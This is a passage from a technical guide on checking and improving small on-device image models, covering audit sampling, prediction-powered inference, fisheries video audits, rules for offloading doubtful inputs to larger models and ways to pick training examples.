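An input with twice the average chance of being checked therefore counts half as much. The ideal chance is proportional to the size of the model's error on that input. Nobody knows this error in advance, so a *surrogate* model estimates it. When answers are either right or wrong, the usual rule makes the chance proportional to the square root of the estimated probability of error. In the example camera, this probability is 20% for low-confidence images and 0.6% for high-confidence ones, so a low-confidence image is about 5.8 times as likely to be checked. With 200 checks, this gives roughly 47 low-confidence images and 153 high-confidence ones, which is almost exactly the best split.

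*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a weighted active sample is better than a random one only if its probabilities reduce the variation in the estimate, since both give the right answer on average. Badly chosen probabilities can increase the variation. If the surrogate gives the leopard in deep shade a one-in-10,000 chance of being checked, that one error counts as 10,000 when the image is checked. The usual safeguard is to pick some inputs at random. If a tenth of the 200 daily checks are picked this way, every image has at least a 0.2% chance of being checked, and no error can count for more than about 500.

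*Active Testing* reports much more precise estimates than random sampling gives for the same number of labels. But Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* that plain random sampling beat standard active testing on two image datasets. They suggest that the surrogate tracked the real errors poorly, even though it was a neural network using features from a strong image model. An edge device that has only its own confidence scores may well do no better, particularly in fog. Before relying on active testing, an operator could compare the two methods on a few thousand labelled pictures from the camera's memory card.

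The surrogate did not change during those image tests, so the program could have picked every input in advance. That suits an edge device, which could choose a day's pictures all at once instead of waiting for a person to label each one before choosing the next.

### Adding a larger model's labels

A larger model can label far more pictures than a person can, but its labels are not the ground truth. Grading one model by another's answers can make the weaker one look too accurate, as Kim and colleagues found with language models. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses the larger model's labels for every picture and a person's labels to correct them:

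miss rate = miss rate according to the larger model, on all pictures + average of (person's label − larger model's label), on the checked pictures

A label of 1 means an animal and 0 means none. Suppose a ranger collects the example camera's memory card after 30 days, and a larger model labels all 291,000 images that the camera called empty. Each day's 9,700 images include 97 missed animals. The larger model finds 63 of these and wrongly flags 20 empty images, so its estimate of the miss rate is 83 out of 9,700, or 0.86%.

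In the 3,000 images that the operator checked by eye, the larger model will have overlooked 10 or 11 animals and wrongly flagged about six images. The correction is therefore about +0.14 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 1%. The 95% interval is now 0.73% to 1.27%, instead of 0.64% to 1.36%. Without the larger model, the operator would have needed about 5,300 checks to get an interval that narrow. If the larger model's misses were unrelated to the camera's, so that it found 87 of the 97 animals, the interval would be 0.80% to 1.20%.

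If the larger model is poor, this estimate stays unbiased because the person's labels correct for the model's mistakes, but the interval could widen. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues therefore multiply the model's contribution by a number λ, from 0 (the model is ignored) to 1 (it is used in full). If the true and predicted errors vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 narrows the interval when their correlation, ρ, is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 does so when ρ is above 0.25. The best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². In the example, ρ is about 0.7, so the variance roughly halves.

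Their own method combines this correction with active testing. They tested it on four tabular and two image datasets, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. Its typical error was lower than that of random sampling or standard active testing in nearly every case, although on one image dataset λ = 1 did no better than random sampling. A rival method, which fills in the missing labels with a model's predictions, was sometimes more accurate with very few labels, but it is biased, and the bias matters more as the number of labels grows.

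The hardest condition to meet on edge devices is that the larger model must examine every picture in the pool. The example camera can upload only 2% of its pictures, so the operator must either wait for the memory card or find enough power to run the larger model on the device, perhaps slowly overnight. The pictures that the person labels must also come from this pool, each with a known chance of being selected. The intervals are approximations that improve with more labels. The tests measured errors that vary by degree rather than rare misses, so an operator should not trust the approximation when the sample contains only two or three missed animals.

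### Video audits on fishing boats

Fisheries regulators already run audits of this kind. A skipper logs the catch, cameras record the deck, and reviewers compare some of the footage with the log. Like an edge device's decisions, the log is a complete record that takes little effort to produce but may be wrong.

British Columbia introduced such a scheme in 2006 for boats that catch groundfish with hooks or traps. *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates* (Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk, 2009) examined its third year. Reviewers count every fish in the video of a random 10% of each trip's hauls, and at least one haul. If the video and the log differ by more than a set tolerance, the skipper may have to pay for a review of the whole trip and take an observer on the next one. Reviewing all the video from every boat would have made the fishery uneconomical for many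 of them. Archipelago Marine Research (2011), a monitoring company, put the cost of the audit at about 200 Canadian dollars per day at sea, or 3% of the value of the catch. Full video review would have raised the cost by about 150%, and human observers by about 300%.

The committee of fishers and government managers designed the audit to check individual logs, but Stanley and colleagues realised it could also estimate the total catch. For each part of the fleet, they multiplied the average catch per reviewed haul by the number of hauls. *Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009) gives the figures for yelloweye rockfish. Reviewers watched 2,968 of 24,916 hauls, which led to an estimate of 71,666 fish, compared with 72,384 in the logs.

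The close match is less conclusive than it looks, because the 95% interval runs from 52,440 to 94,398, and logs that left out a fifth of the catch could have fallen within it. Comparing the two counts for the same hauls gives stronger evidence. In the reviewed hauls, the reviewers counted 8,101 fish and the skippers 8,099. Prediction-powered inference would start from the logs' total and add the average difference, 2/2,968 of a fish per haul, for all 24,916 hauls, giving about 72,400 fish. Its interval would probably be much narrower, because the catch varies greatly from haul to haul but a log and a video of the same haul mostly agree. The difference of only two fish was partly luck, because the logs were 44 fish short in one region and 42 over in the other.

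A haul on a three-haul trip had a one-in-three chance of review and a haul on a 14-haul trip had a one-in-14 chance, but the estimate also treats all hauls in the same part of the fleet as equally likely to be reviewed. This biases the estimate if short trips catch more or less per haul than long ones. Weighting each haul to account for its actual chance of review would remove the bias.

Missing footage is a more serious problem. About 6% of trips had no review. Some equipment broke down, and in the early years some crews did not switch it on. On other trips, slime on the lens or poor light made a haul unreadable, and the reviewers picked another at random. Replacing hauls this way is harmless only if unreadable hauls resemble readable ones, and a crew could deliberately make the footage unreadable for hauls it wanted to hide.

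The same gap could affect the example camera, since uploads may fail more often in bad weather. Suppose 6% of its 3,000 audit pictures never arrive and the operator finds 28 missed animals in the other 2,820. The miss rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the lost pictures shows an animal, to 6.9%, if they all do. The upper figure is very unlikely, but the operator should count the missing pictures and try to recover some of them from the memory card.

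Other countries review different shares. In Australia, reviewers check a random selection of at least 10% of each boat's hauls and at least one haul a month, according to EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring*. In the north-eastern United States, the American fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, set the rate at 35% for boats already in the audit programme and 50% for new ones, according to its *Fishing Year 2024 Electronic Monitoring Program Video Review Rates Northeast*. NOAA Fisheries (2023) had calculated the 35% rate to keep the standard error to no more than 30% of the estimate for each groundfish species, allowing for trips that did not pass review. A boat that achieved only 30% one year received a target of 41% for the next.

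NOAA's letter adds that the same precision target was not enough to decide how many trips needed a human monitor, because of observer bias. Crews may fish differently with an observer on board, and observing more trips then narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias. Cameras that record every haul reduce this problem if reviewers choose which hauls to check afterwards, since the crew cannot know which ones they will pick.

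New Zealand reviews a mix of random and targeted footage from fishing boats. 1News' *Fears for NZ dolphins as commercial fishing vessels going unmonitored* (2024) reports that at least 5% of each boat's footage is reviewed at random. A review that small is unlikely to find a rare event, though the article quotes a claim that the chances of seeing something are "quite high". If a boat catches two dolphins in a year on separate hauls and hides both, a 5% review has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers had actually watched 1,700 of about 5,500 hauls, or 31%, which would raise the chance to about half. Seafood New Zealand's *The value add of cameras* puts the share for the year to June 2025 at 27%, with a focus on trips involving protected species. That focus makes sense for finding dolphins, but the capture rate in the targeted footage would probably overstate the rate for the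 whole fleet.

The cameras seem to have greatly changed what skippers report. RNZ (2024) reports that recorded dolphin captures rose sevenfold after the cameras arrived, compared with the period from 2018 until then, and that the recorded volume of discarded fish rose by 46%. The industry body said fishers may be taking more care over their reports. If the true number of dolphin captures did not change, the earlier records left out about six in every seven.

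### When the reviewer is wrong

An audit treats the reviewer's answer as ground truth, but reviewers make mistakes too. In British Columbia, some rockfish species look so similar on video that managers require crews to keep every rockfish so that somebody can identify it at the dock.

Even a low rate of false sightings can distort the results when real events are rare. Suppose a reviewer goes through the 3,000 "empty" images from the example camera, spots 90% of the missed animals and mistakes 0.5% of the truly empty pictures for animals. The reviewer will report 27 of the 30 real animals and about 15 that are not there, for an apparent miss rate of 1.4%. If the operator knows both of the reviewer's error rates, the true rate is

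(apparent rate − false rate) / (share spotted − false rate) = (1.4% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) ≈ 1%

The operator can measure the reviewer's error rates by slipping in pictures whose contents are already known. Asking a colleague to recheck the 42 reported animals is often easier. It takes a few minutes and should remove most of the 15 false reports.

Finding the three animals that the reviewer overlooked takes more work. Suppose the colleague independently searches the same 3,000 pictures and finds 20 real animals, 18 of which the reviewer also found. The reviewer found 90% of the colleague's animals, so the reviewer's 27 are probably about 90% of the total, which would be about 30. This assumes that the two people's misses are unrelated. Both are likely to overlook the leopard in deep shade, so the real total is probably somewhat higher.

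Software that helps reviewers can make them more likely to make the same mistakes as the model. AFMA (2026), Australia's fisheries regulator, has built its video review software to support AI tools that speed up the work. If such a tool marks the interesting moments and reviewers skip the rest, they will tend to miss whatever it misses. Reviewers checking an audit sample should therefore see the footage without the model's output.

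### Events that never reached the sensor

An audit sample can include only what the device recorded. According to AFMA's *E-monitoring Expansion Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the cameras on Australian boats start when the hydraulic gear runs and can continue for 30 to 90 minutes to record the crew processing the catch. If a crew member throws a fish overboard after the recording stops, it has no chance of appearing in the audit, and weighting the sample cannot correct for that. Fang and colleagues' river cameras extract a clip only when a motion detector detects movement, so even their random sentinel clips cannot reveal a salmon that the detector missed. The example camera takes a picture every nine seconds, so an animal can cross the scene between two pictures.

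An independent sensor can reveal some of these events. In British Columbia, contractors count the fish on the dock as crews unload them. If the log lists more fish than the contractors count, the crew may have dumped some after logging them. A wildlife operator could place a second camera at the same site and record continuously during randomly chosen hours. If the second camera shows 40 animals passing and the first one reported 26 of them, the recall of the whole system is about 65%, counting animals that never triggered it as misses. Both cameras will do badly in fog, so a different kind of sensor is better where one is available. A GPS collar can show that an elephant walked past in the dark.

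The operator can also stage test events. Someone might lead a cow past the camera at a recorded time, or play an elephant's call through a loudspeaker near a forest microphone. This tests the whole system, from the sensor to the ranger's phone, so it would also expose lost messages like the 226 alerts that never arrived in the Gabon elephant trial. Feeding a stored picture straight into the model is easier but tests only the model.

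If 17 of 20 planted events produce an alert, the measured recall is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 97%. That interval applies only to events like the planted ones. A cow at noon, ten metres away, is much easier to detect than a leopard at dusk, so the tests should vary the time, distance and weather to resemble real visits. Even then, planted events are better for showing that a system has stopped working than for estimating how many wild animals it misses.

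## When should a device ask a larger model to decide?

Offloading is for pictures that need a better answer immediately because a ranger may act on it, whereas an operator can check audit pictures weeks later. In *hierarchical inference*, the local model classifies every input, and the device sends only the doubtful ones to the remote model, whose answer replaces the local one. An upload is worthwhile if the expected reduction in errors outweighs the resources it uses, but the device has to estimate that reduction without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

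### The cost of an upload

Let a wrong answer carry a penalty of 1 and an upload a penalty of *g*, which covers energy, delay and data charges. Assume for now that the remote model is always right. If the local answer has a probability *e* of being wrong, the average penalty is *e* for keeping it and *g* for sending the input. The device should therefore send the input when *e* is at least *g*.

Real costs can be in any unit. Moothedath and colleagues convert them with the formula

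*g* = (cost of upload − cost of correct local answer) / (cost of wrong local answer − cost of correct local answer)

If a correct local answer costs 1 cent, an upload 6 cents and a wrong local answer 101 cents, *g* is 5/100, or 0.05.

The example camera gets 20% of its low-confidence images wrong and 0.6% of the others, so at that price it should send only the low-confidence ones. The table gives the cost of a day's decisions under different policies. Only the policies in the first and last rows stay within the camera's limit of 200 images.

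| Policy | Upload cost | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nothing | 0 | 157 | 157 |
| Send everything to a perfect remote model | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Send the 500 low-confidence images to a perfect remote model | 25 | 57 | 82 |
| Send the same 500 to a remote model that gets 10% of them wrong | 25 | 107 | 132 |
| Send 200 of the 500 at random to a perfect remote model | 10 | 117 | 127 |

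Sending everything removes every error but costs more than three times as much as sending nothing. If the remote model is wrong with probability *r*, the device should send an input only when *e* is at least *g* + *r*. For the low-confidence images, uploading is therefore not worthwhile if the remote model gets more than 15% of them wrong.

The camera could improve on the last row by sending its 200 least confident images instead of a random 200. If those contained 60 errors rather than 40, the total would fall from 127 to 107. To stay within a limit of 200 uploads a day, the camera has to raise *g* until only 200 images qualify.

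### When a missed animal is worse than a false alarm

As before, let *p* be the probability of an animal, *M* the loss from a missed animal and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Uploading, with expected loss *g*, is better than either staying silent or reporting when *p* is between *g*/*M* and 1 − *g*/*F*. If *M* and *F* are both 1 and *g* is 0.05, the camera should upload images with a probability between 5% and 95%. If *M* is 10 instead, the lower limit drops to 0.5%, so the camera should upload an image that is 99% likely to be empty.

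Heavier penalties for misses therefore greatly increase the number of images worth uploading. On average, 1% of the 9,700 images that the example camera labels "empty" contain an animal. If the penalty for each miss is 10, the total penalty is 970 a day for keeping all of these images and 485 for sending them all to a perfect remote model. A camera that could not rank the images would do better to send them all, but that is almost 50 times what its connection can carry.

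### Learning from the remote model's replies

Applying the rule requires knowing the error rate at each level of confidence. An engineer could estimate it from labelled pictures, but the rate may be different in the field. Moothedath and colleagues therefore designed algorithms that learn the best threshold while the device is in use. This is difficult because the device gets the larger model's answer only for inputs it sends, so its confident mistakes normally go undetected.

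Their starting point is HIL-F, which assumes that the device somehow learns the right answer for every input, as it might if a user corrected it. HIL-F gives each possible threshold a weight. After each image, it works out what every threshold would have cost and multiplies the weight by

exp(−learning rate × cost)

For example, HIL-F might start with equal weights on three thresholds, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and receive an image that the local model classifies with a confidence of 0.8. The device would keep the local answer under the two lower thresholds and send the image under the highest. If the local answer is wrong, the losses are 1, 1 and 0.05. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 0.37, 0.37 and 0.95. HIL-F decides at random in proportion to the weights, so its chance of keeping the local answer for the next image with a confidence of 0.8 falls from 67% to 44%. In practice, the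 learning rate is much lower, so a single error has little effect.

HIL-N is the version for devices that get replies only for the images they upload. With a small probability ε, it uploads an image it would otherwise have kept. Each local error found this way counts as 1/ε errors, so with ε at 5%, one error counts as 20. Audit samples use the same correction. HIL-N does not use the replies to its other uploads to estimate local errors, which wastes information but keeps the estimate right on average.

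### What regret measures

*Regret* is the difference between what an algorithm's decisions cost and what the best single threshold would have cost, if somebody had known it from the start. For HIL-N, after *T* images, the expected regret is at most

*Tg*ε + *T* × learning rate / (2ε) + ln(1/λ) / learning rate

where λ is the smallest gap between two different confidence values. Raising ε increases the first term, which is the price of the random uploads, but reduces the second, which reflects how noisy the error estimates are. With the best settings, the bound grows in proportion to *T* to the power of two-thirds. The total keeps rising, but the average regret per image approaches zero.

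Moothedath and colleagues tested both algorithms on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They set the upload penalty to 0.5 and assumed that the remote model was perfect. The small local model classified only 43% of the 3,925 images correctly.

| Policy | Uploads | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 2,230 | 2,230 |
| Send everything | 3,925 | 0 | 1,963 |
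| HIL-N | 3,056 | 191 | 1,719 |
| HIL-F | 2,626 | 304 | 1,617 |
| Best fixed threshold | 2,588 | 303 | 1,597 |
| Send only the wrong answers | 2,230 | 0 | 1,115 |

HIL-N's loss was 8% higher than that of the best fixed threshold, a modest increase given that it learns from partial feedback. Even the best threshold's loss was 43% higher than that of sending only the wrong answers. For this model, recognising errors better would therefore reduce the loss far more than learning the threshold better.

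*Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge* (2025) extends the weighting method to tasks where one kind of error is worse than the other. The extended method gives each combination of thresholds a weight, and its regret also grows with *T* to the power of two-thirds.

### Stopping the experiments sooner

*Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (Chattopadhyay, Sutar and colleagues, 2025) proposes HI-LCB, an algorithm that needs far fewer exploratory uploads. It assumes that each confidence level has a fixed error rate and that accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

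For each level, the device stores two numbers: how many images it has sent and how often the local answer matched the remote one. If the upload cost is unknown, it also stores the average cost and the number of uploads behind it. With 16 levels of confidence, that is only 34 numbers. The device then calculates a cautious estimate of accuracy, called a *lower confidence bound*:

observed accuracy − √(α ln *t* / images sent at this level)

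Here *t* is the number of images so far and α controls how cautious the estimate is. The device keeps an image if 1 minus this bound is less than *g*, and otherwise sends it. At first the bound is very low, so the device sends every image.

HI-LCB can also apply what it has learned at lower confidence levels to higher ones. If the device's answers at 80% confidence have proved at least 97% accurate, it applies the same minimum to answers at 90% confidence. HI-LCB-lite leaves out this step, so its computation per image doesn't grow with the number of levels.

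If the example camera has only two confidence levels, low and high, its high-confidence images have an error rate of 0.6%. The camera stops sending them when the square-root term falls below 0.044, the gap between that rate and the upload cost of 0.05. With α at 0.52, the value Chattopadhyay and colleagues used in their main tests, the camera must first send about 2,060 high-confidence images, which it captures in roughly five hours. Its real connection could not send them that fast, and at 200 random images a day the camera would need about 17 days.

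The device never completely stops exploring, because ln *t* keeps growing and the bound slowly becomes more conservative. Over the first year, it would send about 4,060 high-confidence images. With its recommended settings for a year and the same two levels, HIL-N would pick about 123,000 images at random, or about 340 a day. The regret bounds of the two methods differ in the same way.

| Period | HIL-N: maximum expected regret | HI-LCB: maximum expected regret |
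|---|---|---|
| One day | 360 | 440 |
| One year | 18,400 | 720 |

The best threshold saves 75 a day compared with sending nothing. HI-LCB's bound therefore guarantees a net saving after about eight days, and HIL-N's bound guarantees one after almost four months. Both algorithms may do better than their bounds.

HI-LCB's bound grows with ln *T*. Going from 10,000 images to a million multiplies ln *T* by 1.5, but *T* to the power of two-thirds by more than 21. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the improvement to the assumption that accuracy rises with confidence. This can only partly explain it, because HI-LCB-lite doesn't use the order of the confidence levels and its bound also grows with ln *T*. The assumption of a fixed error rate at each level seems to matter more, and HIL-N's bound holds without it, for any sequence of right and wrong answers.

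The bound is also weaker when an error rate is close to the upload cost. If a level had an error rate of 4.9% and *g* were 5%, the device would need millions of uploads to be sure that it should keep that level's images. Uploading them unnecessarily would raise the expected loss by only 0.001 per image, but on a limited connection these uploads would crowd out more useful ones.

### A small saving in the tests

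Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their algorithms with Hedge-HI, a later relative of HIL-N, on 100,000 images from each of three datasets. They again assumed a perfect remote model and set the upload cost at 0.5.

| Dataset | Hedge-HI: uploads | Hedge-HI: accuracy | HI-LCB: uploads | HI-LCB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36.1% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 89.6% | 33.3% | 90.3% |
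| CIFAR-100 | 49.3% | 85.4% | 62.0% | 92.3% |

HI-LCB is more accurate than Hedge-HI mainly because it sends more images. On ImageNet, the combined penalty for uploads and errors is 0.317 per image for Hedge-HI and 0.314 for HI-LCB. HI-LCB's total is only about 1% lower on all three datasets. The difference in regret looks much larger because regret leaves out the penalty that the best threshold would also have incurred. Hedge-HI did better at the very start of each run, while HI-LCB was still sending nearly everything. HI-LCB-lite performed almost as well as HI-LCB, so it is the more sensible choice for a very small chip.

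### If the remote model is wrong

These algorithms treat the remote model's answer as the truth. Moothedath and colleagues justify this by arguing that neither the device nor the server can check it. They also analyse an imperfect remote model, but the device still has to get the remote model's error rate from an outside source.

The assumption can make a system with a good local model perform badly. Suppose the example camera is in a forest unlike any in the remote model's training data, and the remote model gets 5% of the high-confidence images wrong. The two models will then disagree on about 5.5% of those images, mostly because of the remote model's mistakes. HI-LCB would count each disagreement as a local error, estimate a local error rate above the upload cost and keep sending all 9,500 images. The uploads would cost 475 a day and increase the number of errors on these images from 57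 to 475.

Mistakes that both models make have the opposite effect. If both miss the leopard in deep shade, the device records its own answer as correct and becomes more likely to keep such images instead of uploading them. In either case, an operator can detect the problem by having a person label some of the uploads.

### If confidence changes its meaning

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that accuracy rose with confidence, with rare exceptions, on three combinations of model and dataset. They drew the images for their main tests at random from the same datasets, so this link could not change during a run. The link can change in the field, however. When Ghanathe and Wilton tested their largest network on damaged images, its accuracy fell far more than its confidence did.

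If we again ignore the limit on uploads, the example camera sends less than one confident image a day after a year of HI-LCB. Suppose one day of fog then raises the error rate among its confident answers from 0.6% to 20%. The camera has only about a one-in-seven chance of uploading any of the new errors, and if it uploads none, the fog goes unnoticed.

If an error gets through early in the day, the estimate falls enough for the camera to start sending its confident images again. That is the right response to fog, but the camera would continue for four or five days after the weather cleared, because the stored average still includes the foggy images. An engineer could shorten this by using only recent uploads or by resetting the averages after a drift alarm. HIL-N's steady random uploads would reveal the fog sooner, so they are useful when conditions change, even though they look wasteful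 in a stable test.

### Sending only what the remote model can correct

An upload helps only if the local model is wrong and the remote model is right. Here is one way the two models' answers could overlap on the example camera's 500 low-confidence images if the remote model gets 10% of them wrong.

| | Remote model right | Remote model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local model right | 380 | 20 |
| Local model wrong | 70 | 30 |

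Sending all 500 corrects 70 errors, adds 20 new ones and costs 132 in total. Sending only the 70 that the remote model can correct would cost 90.5.

Kag, Fedorov and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Edge Inference by Selective Query*, train a small *router* to find those cases. They run both models on labelled training examples and mark each example that only the remote model gets right. The router, a two-layer network on the device, learns to predict this mark from the local model's class scores, with a training penalty for sending too many inputs. The researchers can then retrain the local model with more weight on the examples the router keeps, and the remote model with more weight on those it sends, and repeat the cycle. An operator can later change the share of uploads by adjusting one threshold, without retraining.

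The test used ImageNet and a microcontroller with 320 KB of working memory. The local model took 200 milliseconds and was right 51.1% of the time. The remote model was right 79.9% of the time, but each upload took two seconds. The comparison method uploads inputs with high *entropy*, meaning the local model spreads its probability over many classes.

| Average time per image | Entropy threshold | Router only | Router and both models retrained |
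|---|---|---|---|
| 600 ms | 59.9% | 61.1% | 62.3% |
| 1,000 ms | 67.4% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| 1,400 ms | 74.7% | 76.3% | 77.9% |
| 1,600 ms | 76.9% | 78.7% | 79.5% |

When the average delay is one second, the device sends about 40% of its images to the cloud. At that delay, the complete method is 3.8 percentage points more accurate than the entropy threshold, and the router alone accounts for a little over half of that gain. The best model that would fit on the chip reached only 63.5% accuracy on its own and took 1.4 seconds. Kag and colleagues claim a 25% reduction in delay with no loss of accuracy, but their results show a loss of 0.4 points at 1.6 seconds, a reduction in delay of about 21%.

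The router receives only the local model's scores, so it treats two pictures with the same scores identically, even if the remote model would recognise only one of them. It also learns the strengths of a particular remote model, so an engineer who replaces that model may have to retrain the router.

### A simpler rule that does almost as well

*EdgeBoost* (Said and Landsiedel, 2025) uses the local model's probabilities, rather than a router, to decide which images to send to the larger model. It applies temperature scaling to the local model, then subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. If the difference, or *margin*, is too small, the device sends the image. For example, an image that scores 66% for elephant and 24% for buffalo has a margin of 42 percentage points.

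In the comparison, each method sent the same share of ImageNet images from a local model with 67.6% accuracy to a remote model with 79.9% accuracy.

| Share sent | Entropy threshold | Kag and colleagues' router | EdgeBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 70.9% |
| 20% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| 30% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 76.6% |

The router's lead is at most 0.7 points, so on a small device EdgeBoost's simplicity may matter more. The figures for the other two methods exactly match those in Kag and colleagues' paper. If Said and Landsiedel took them from that paper, slight differences between the models could explain some of the gap.

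Said and Landsiedel also report that calibration improved accuracy by up to eight points. They used the same threshold before and after calibration, but the number of uploads was not the same. In a related test with no remote model, a threshold of 0.3 withheld 25% of the calibrated model's answers but only 11% of the uncalibrated model's. Much of the reported gain may therefore come from sending more images, which an operator could also do without calibration by raising the threshold.

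In their tests with a stronger remote model, uploads became less useful as the device sent more. Sending 10% of the images raised accuracy from 67% to 72%, and sending 32% raised it to 83%, or about one error removed for every two uploads. Matching the remote model's accuracy of 89.5% required sending 73%, and these additional uploads removed only about one error for every six images sent. If one error is as bad as five uploads, a device should stop well before it matches the remote model.

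### Sending part of a picture

A photograph may show one animal clearly and another half hidden, so a device may need help with only part of an image. *Selective Cloud Offloading for Accurate and Efficient Object Detection* (Dehghani, 2025) describes a method that sends only the doubtful regions to the cloud. The local detector runs with a low confidence threshold so that it proposes more boxes, including some false ones. A conformal threshold then determines which classes remain possible for each box. If one class remains, the device accepts it, and if several remain, it sends the region.

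The picture discussed above scores 66% for elephant, 24% for buffalo and 10% for human. If the device keeps classes that score at least 20%, elephant and buffalo remain, so it would send the region. With a threshold of 30%, only elephant remains, so the device would not send it. The stated rule does not cover regions where no class remains, which could easily happen with an unfamiliar animal. A cautious operator would send those regions too.

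Many cloud services charge per image, so Dehghani packs several regions into one square image before sending it. A fast approximate method looks for the smallest square that will hold the regions without overlap, since finding the best arrangement could take several seconds per image. It does not shrink or rotate the regions, because small objects become hard to recognise at low resolution. If a doubtful region filled a tenth of a picture, the example camera could send nearly 2,000 regions a day instead of 200 pictures. However, the camera would need a detector that draws boxes instead of one that only labels whole images.

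This method can't send an animal if the local detector proposes no box for it, and cropping may remove surroundings that would help identify it. The guarantee, like that of any ordinary conformal threshold, doesn't cover the accepted answers on their own. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) addresses this by setting a required level of coverage for the decisions that stay on the device. It defines that level relative to the remote model's probabilities, so an unreliable remote model would weaken the guarantee.

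### Deciding earlier, and choosing whom to ask

Running the local model wastes energy if the device then sends the image anyway. *Budget-Adaptive Routing* (2026) therefore tries to predict from the raw image whether uploading it will help, before the local detector runs. In a test on 3,105 images, uploading improved the result for 38.9% of images in the quarter with the lowest local confidence and 6.1% in the quarter with the highest. It helped with 46.9% of the most crowded scenes and 9.2% of the sparsest. Even in the least confident quarter, most uploads brought no improvement, and uploading made some results worse.

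Deciding what to send also uses resources. For video, *PTC-IoU* (2026) compares the position and movement of bounding boxes over time instead of running another neural network. This simple arithmetic can run on the main processor while the graphics chip continues to detect objects.

Other recent designs offer a choice of larger models. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), each larger model specialises in some of the classes. When confidence is low, the device uses the local model's top few guesses to select a specialist. For example, if those guesses were impala and duiker, a wildlife camera could send the image to a model trained on antelopes. *CR^2* (2026), which is designed for language models, splits the decision between the device and a nearby server. The device decides whether to answer a query itself, using only the query and the operator's preferred balance of accuracy and cost. If it passes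 the query on, the server picks a larger model. *Online Learning for Multi-Layer Hierarchical Inference under Partial and Policy-Dependent Feedback* (2026) considers networks with several layers of computers, where a job can pass through more than one computer before it is answered.

Choosing a specialist model from the local model's guesses works only if those guesses are roughly right. If the camera's top two guesses for a young lion are impala and duiker, it will send the picture to the antelope model, which may have no correct label for it.

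## Which examples should be sent to improve the model?

Suppose a wet branch moves in the wind and the example camera's model is unsure about 100 pictures in a row. A ranger waiting for alerts needs an answer for every picture, because an animal could appear in any of them, but one or two pictures are enough for training. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error on each example, and near-identical pictures change the parameters in nearly the same way. Labelling all 100 therefore has about the same effect as labelling one and counting it 100 times.

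Training examples can also wait, so a device can store a week's pictures and then send the best of 70,000.

### Four ways to rank the same pictures

Engineers usually rank pictures higher for one or more of four reasons: the model's confidence is low (*uncertainty*), the picture is unlike those the operator already holds (*difference*), the camera seldom records such a scene (*rarity*), or the picture is new and so shows what the site looks like now (*recency*). A device can measure difference as the distance between the network's final features for a new picture and for the nearest training picture.

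Here are six invented pictures, with their rank on each criterion in brackets.

| Picture | Confidence | Difference | Similar pictures this month | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet branch | 51% (1) | 0.06 (5) | 2,000 (5=) | 3 days (5) |
| Same branch, nine seconds later | 52% (2) | 0.05 (6) | 2,000 (5=) | 3 days (4) |
| Impala in fog | 65% (3) | 0.70 (2) | 300 (4) | 1 day (3) |
| Porcupine at night | 80% (4) | 0.15 (4) | 3 (3) | 5 hours (2) |
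| White frame from a sensor fault | 90% (5) | 0.95 (1) | 1 (1) | 20 days (6) |
| Leopard in deep shade, labelled "empty" | 99.9% (6) | 0.50 (3) | 2 (2) | 1 hour (1) |

If the device can upload only two pictures, ranking them by uncertainty would select two of the branch. Ranking by difference would select the white frame and the foggy impala, by rarity the white frame and the leopard, and by recency the leopard and the porcupine. Porcupines are rare at this site but common in the training set, and the reverse is true of fog. The white frame ranks first for both difference and rarity but would teach the model nothing about animals, so the device should remove faulty pictures before ranking the rest.

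After each choice, the device also has to recalculate how different the remaining pictures are from those the operator has or will soon have. If it picks the first branch picture, the second will be almost identical to a picture already chosen.

The leopard's ranks are optimistic. A network that scores the picture as 99.9% "empty" has probably computed much the same features as it would for an ordinary shadow, so in practice the picture might not look different or rare. A random sample, a model assertion or a deliberate search for leopards would be more likely to find it.

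### How EdgeSync filters video

*EdgeSync* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) selects video frames by both uncertainty and recency. It uses labels from a larger model in the cloud to keep updating the small models that analyse video near the cameras. The device stores recent frames with its answers and scores each frame on both criteria.

The first score measures how poorly the model fits the frame. It is the entropy of the class probabilities:

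entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

The earlier picture that scored 66% for elephant, 24% for buffalo and 10% for human has an entropy of 0.85. A picture that scored 98%, 1% and 1% would have an entropy of 0.11. Dong and colleagues chose entropy over confidence because modern networks are often poorly calibrated. But entropy is calculated from the same probabilities, so a confident mistake still has low entropy.

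The second score measures timeliness:

timeliness = 1 / [1 + exp(−age / time since the last update)]

As printed, the formula gives the newest frame a timeliness score of 0.50 and the oldest 0.73, although the paper says it favours recent frames. The minus sign may be a misprint, since without it the oldest frame would get 0.27. Either way, timeliness varies by only 0.23, while entropy over six classes can vary by 1.79. The tests gave both scores equal weight, so timeliness probably affected the choice mainly between frames with similar entropy.

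The device adds the two scores and uploads the 70% of frames with the highest totals, along with its own answers. The server labels the frames with the larger model, works out which camera's model has deteriorated most and retrains that model's last layers. It stops when training no longer helps, then sends back only the changed parameters.

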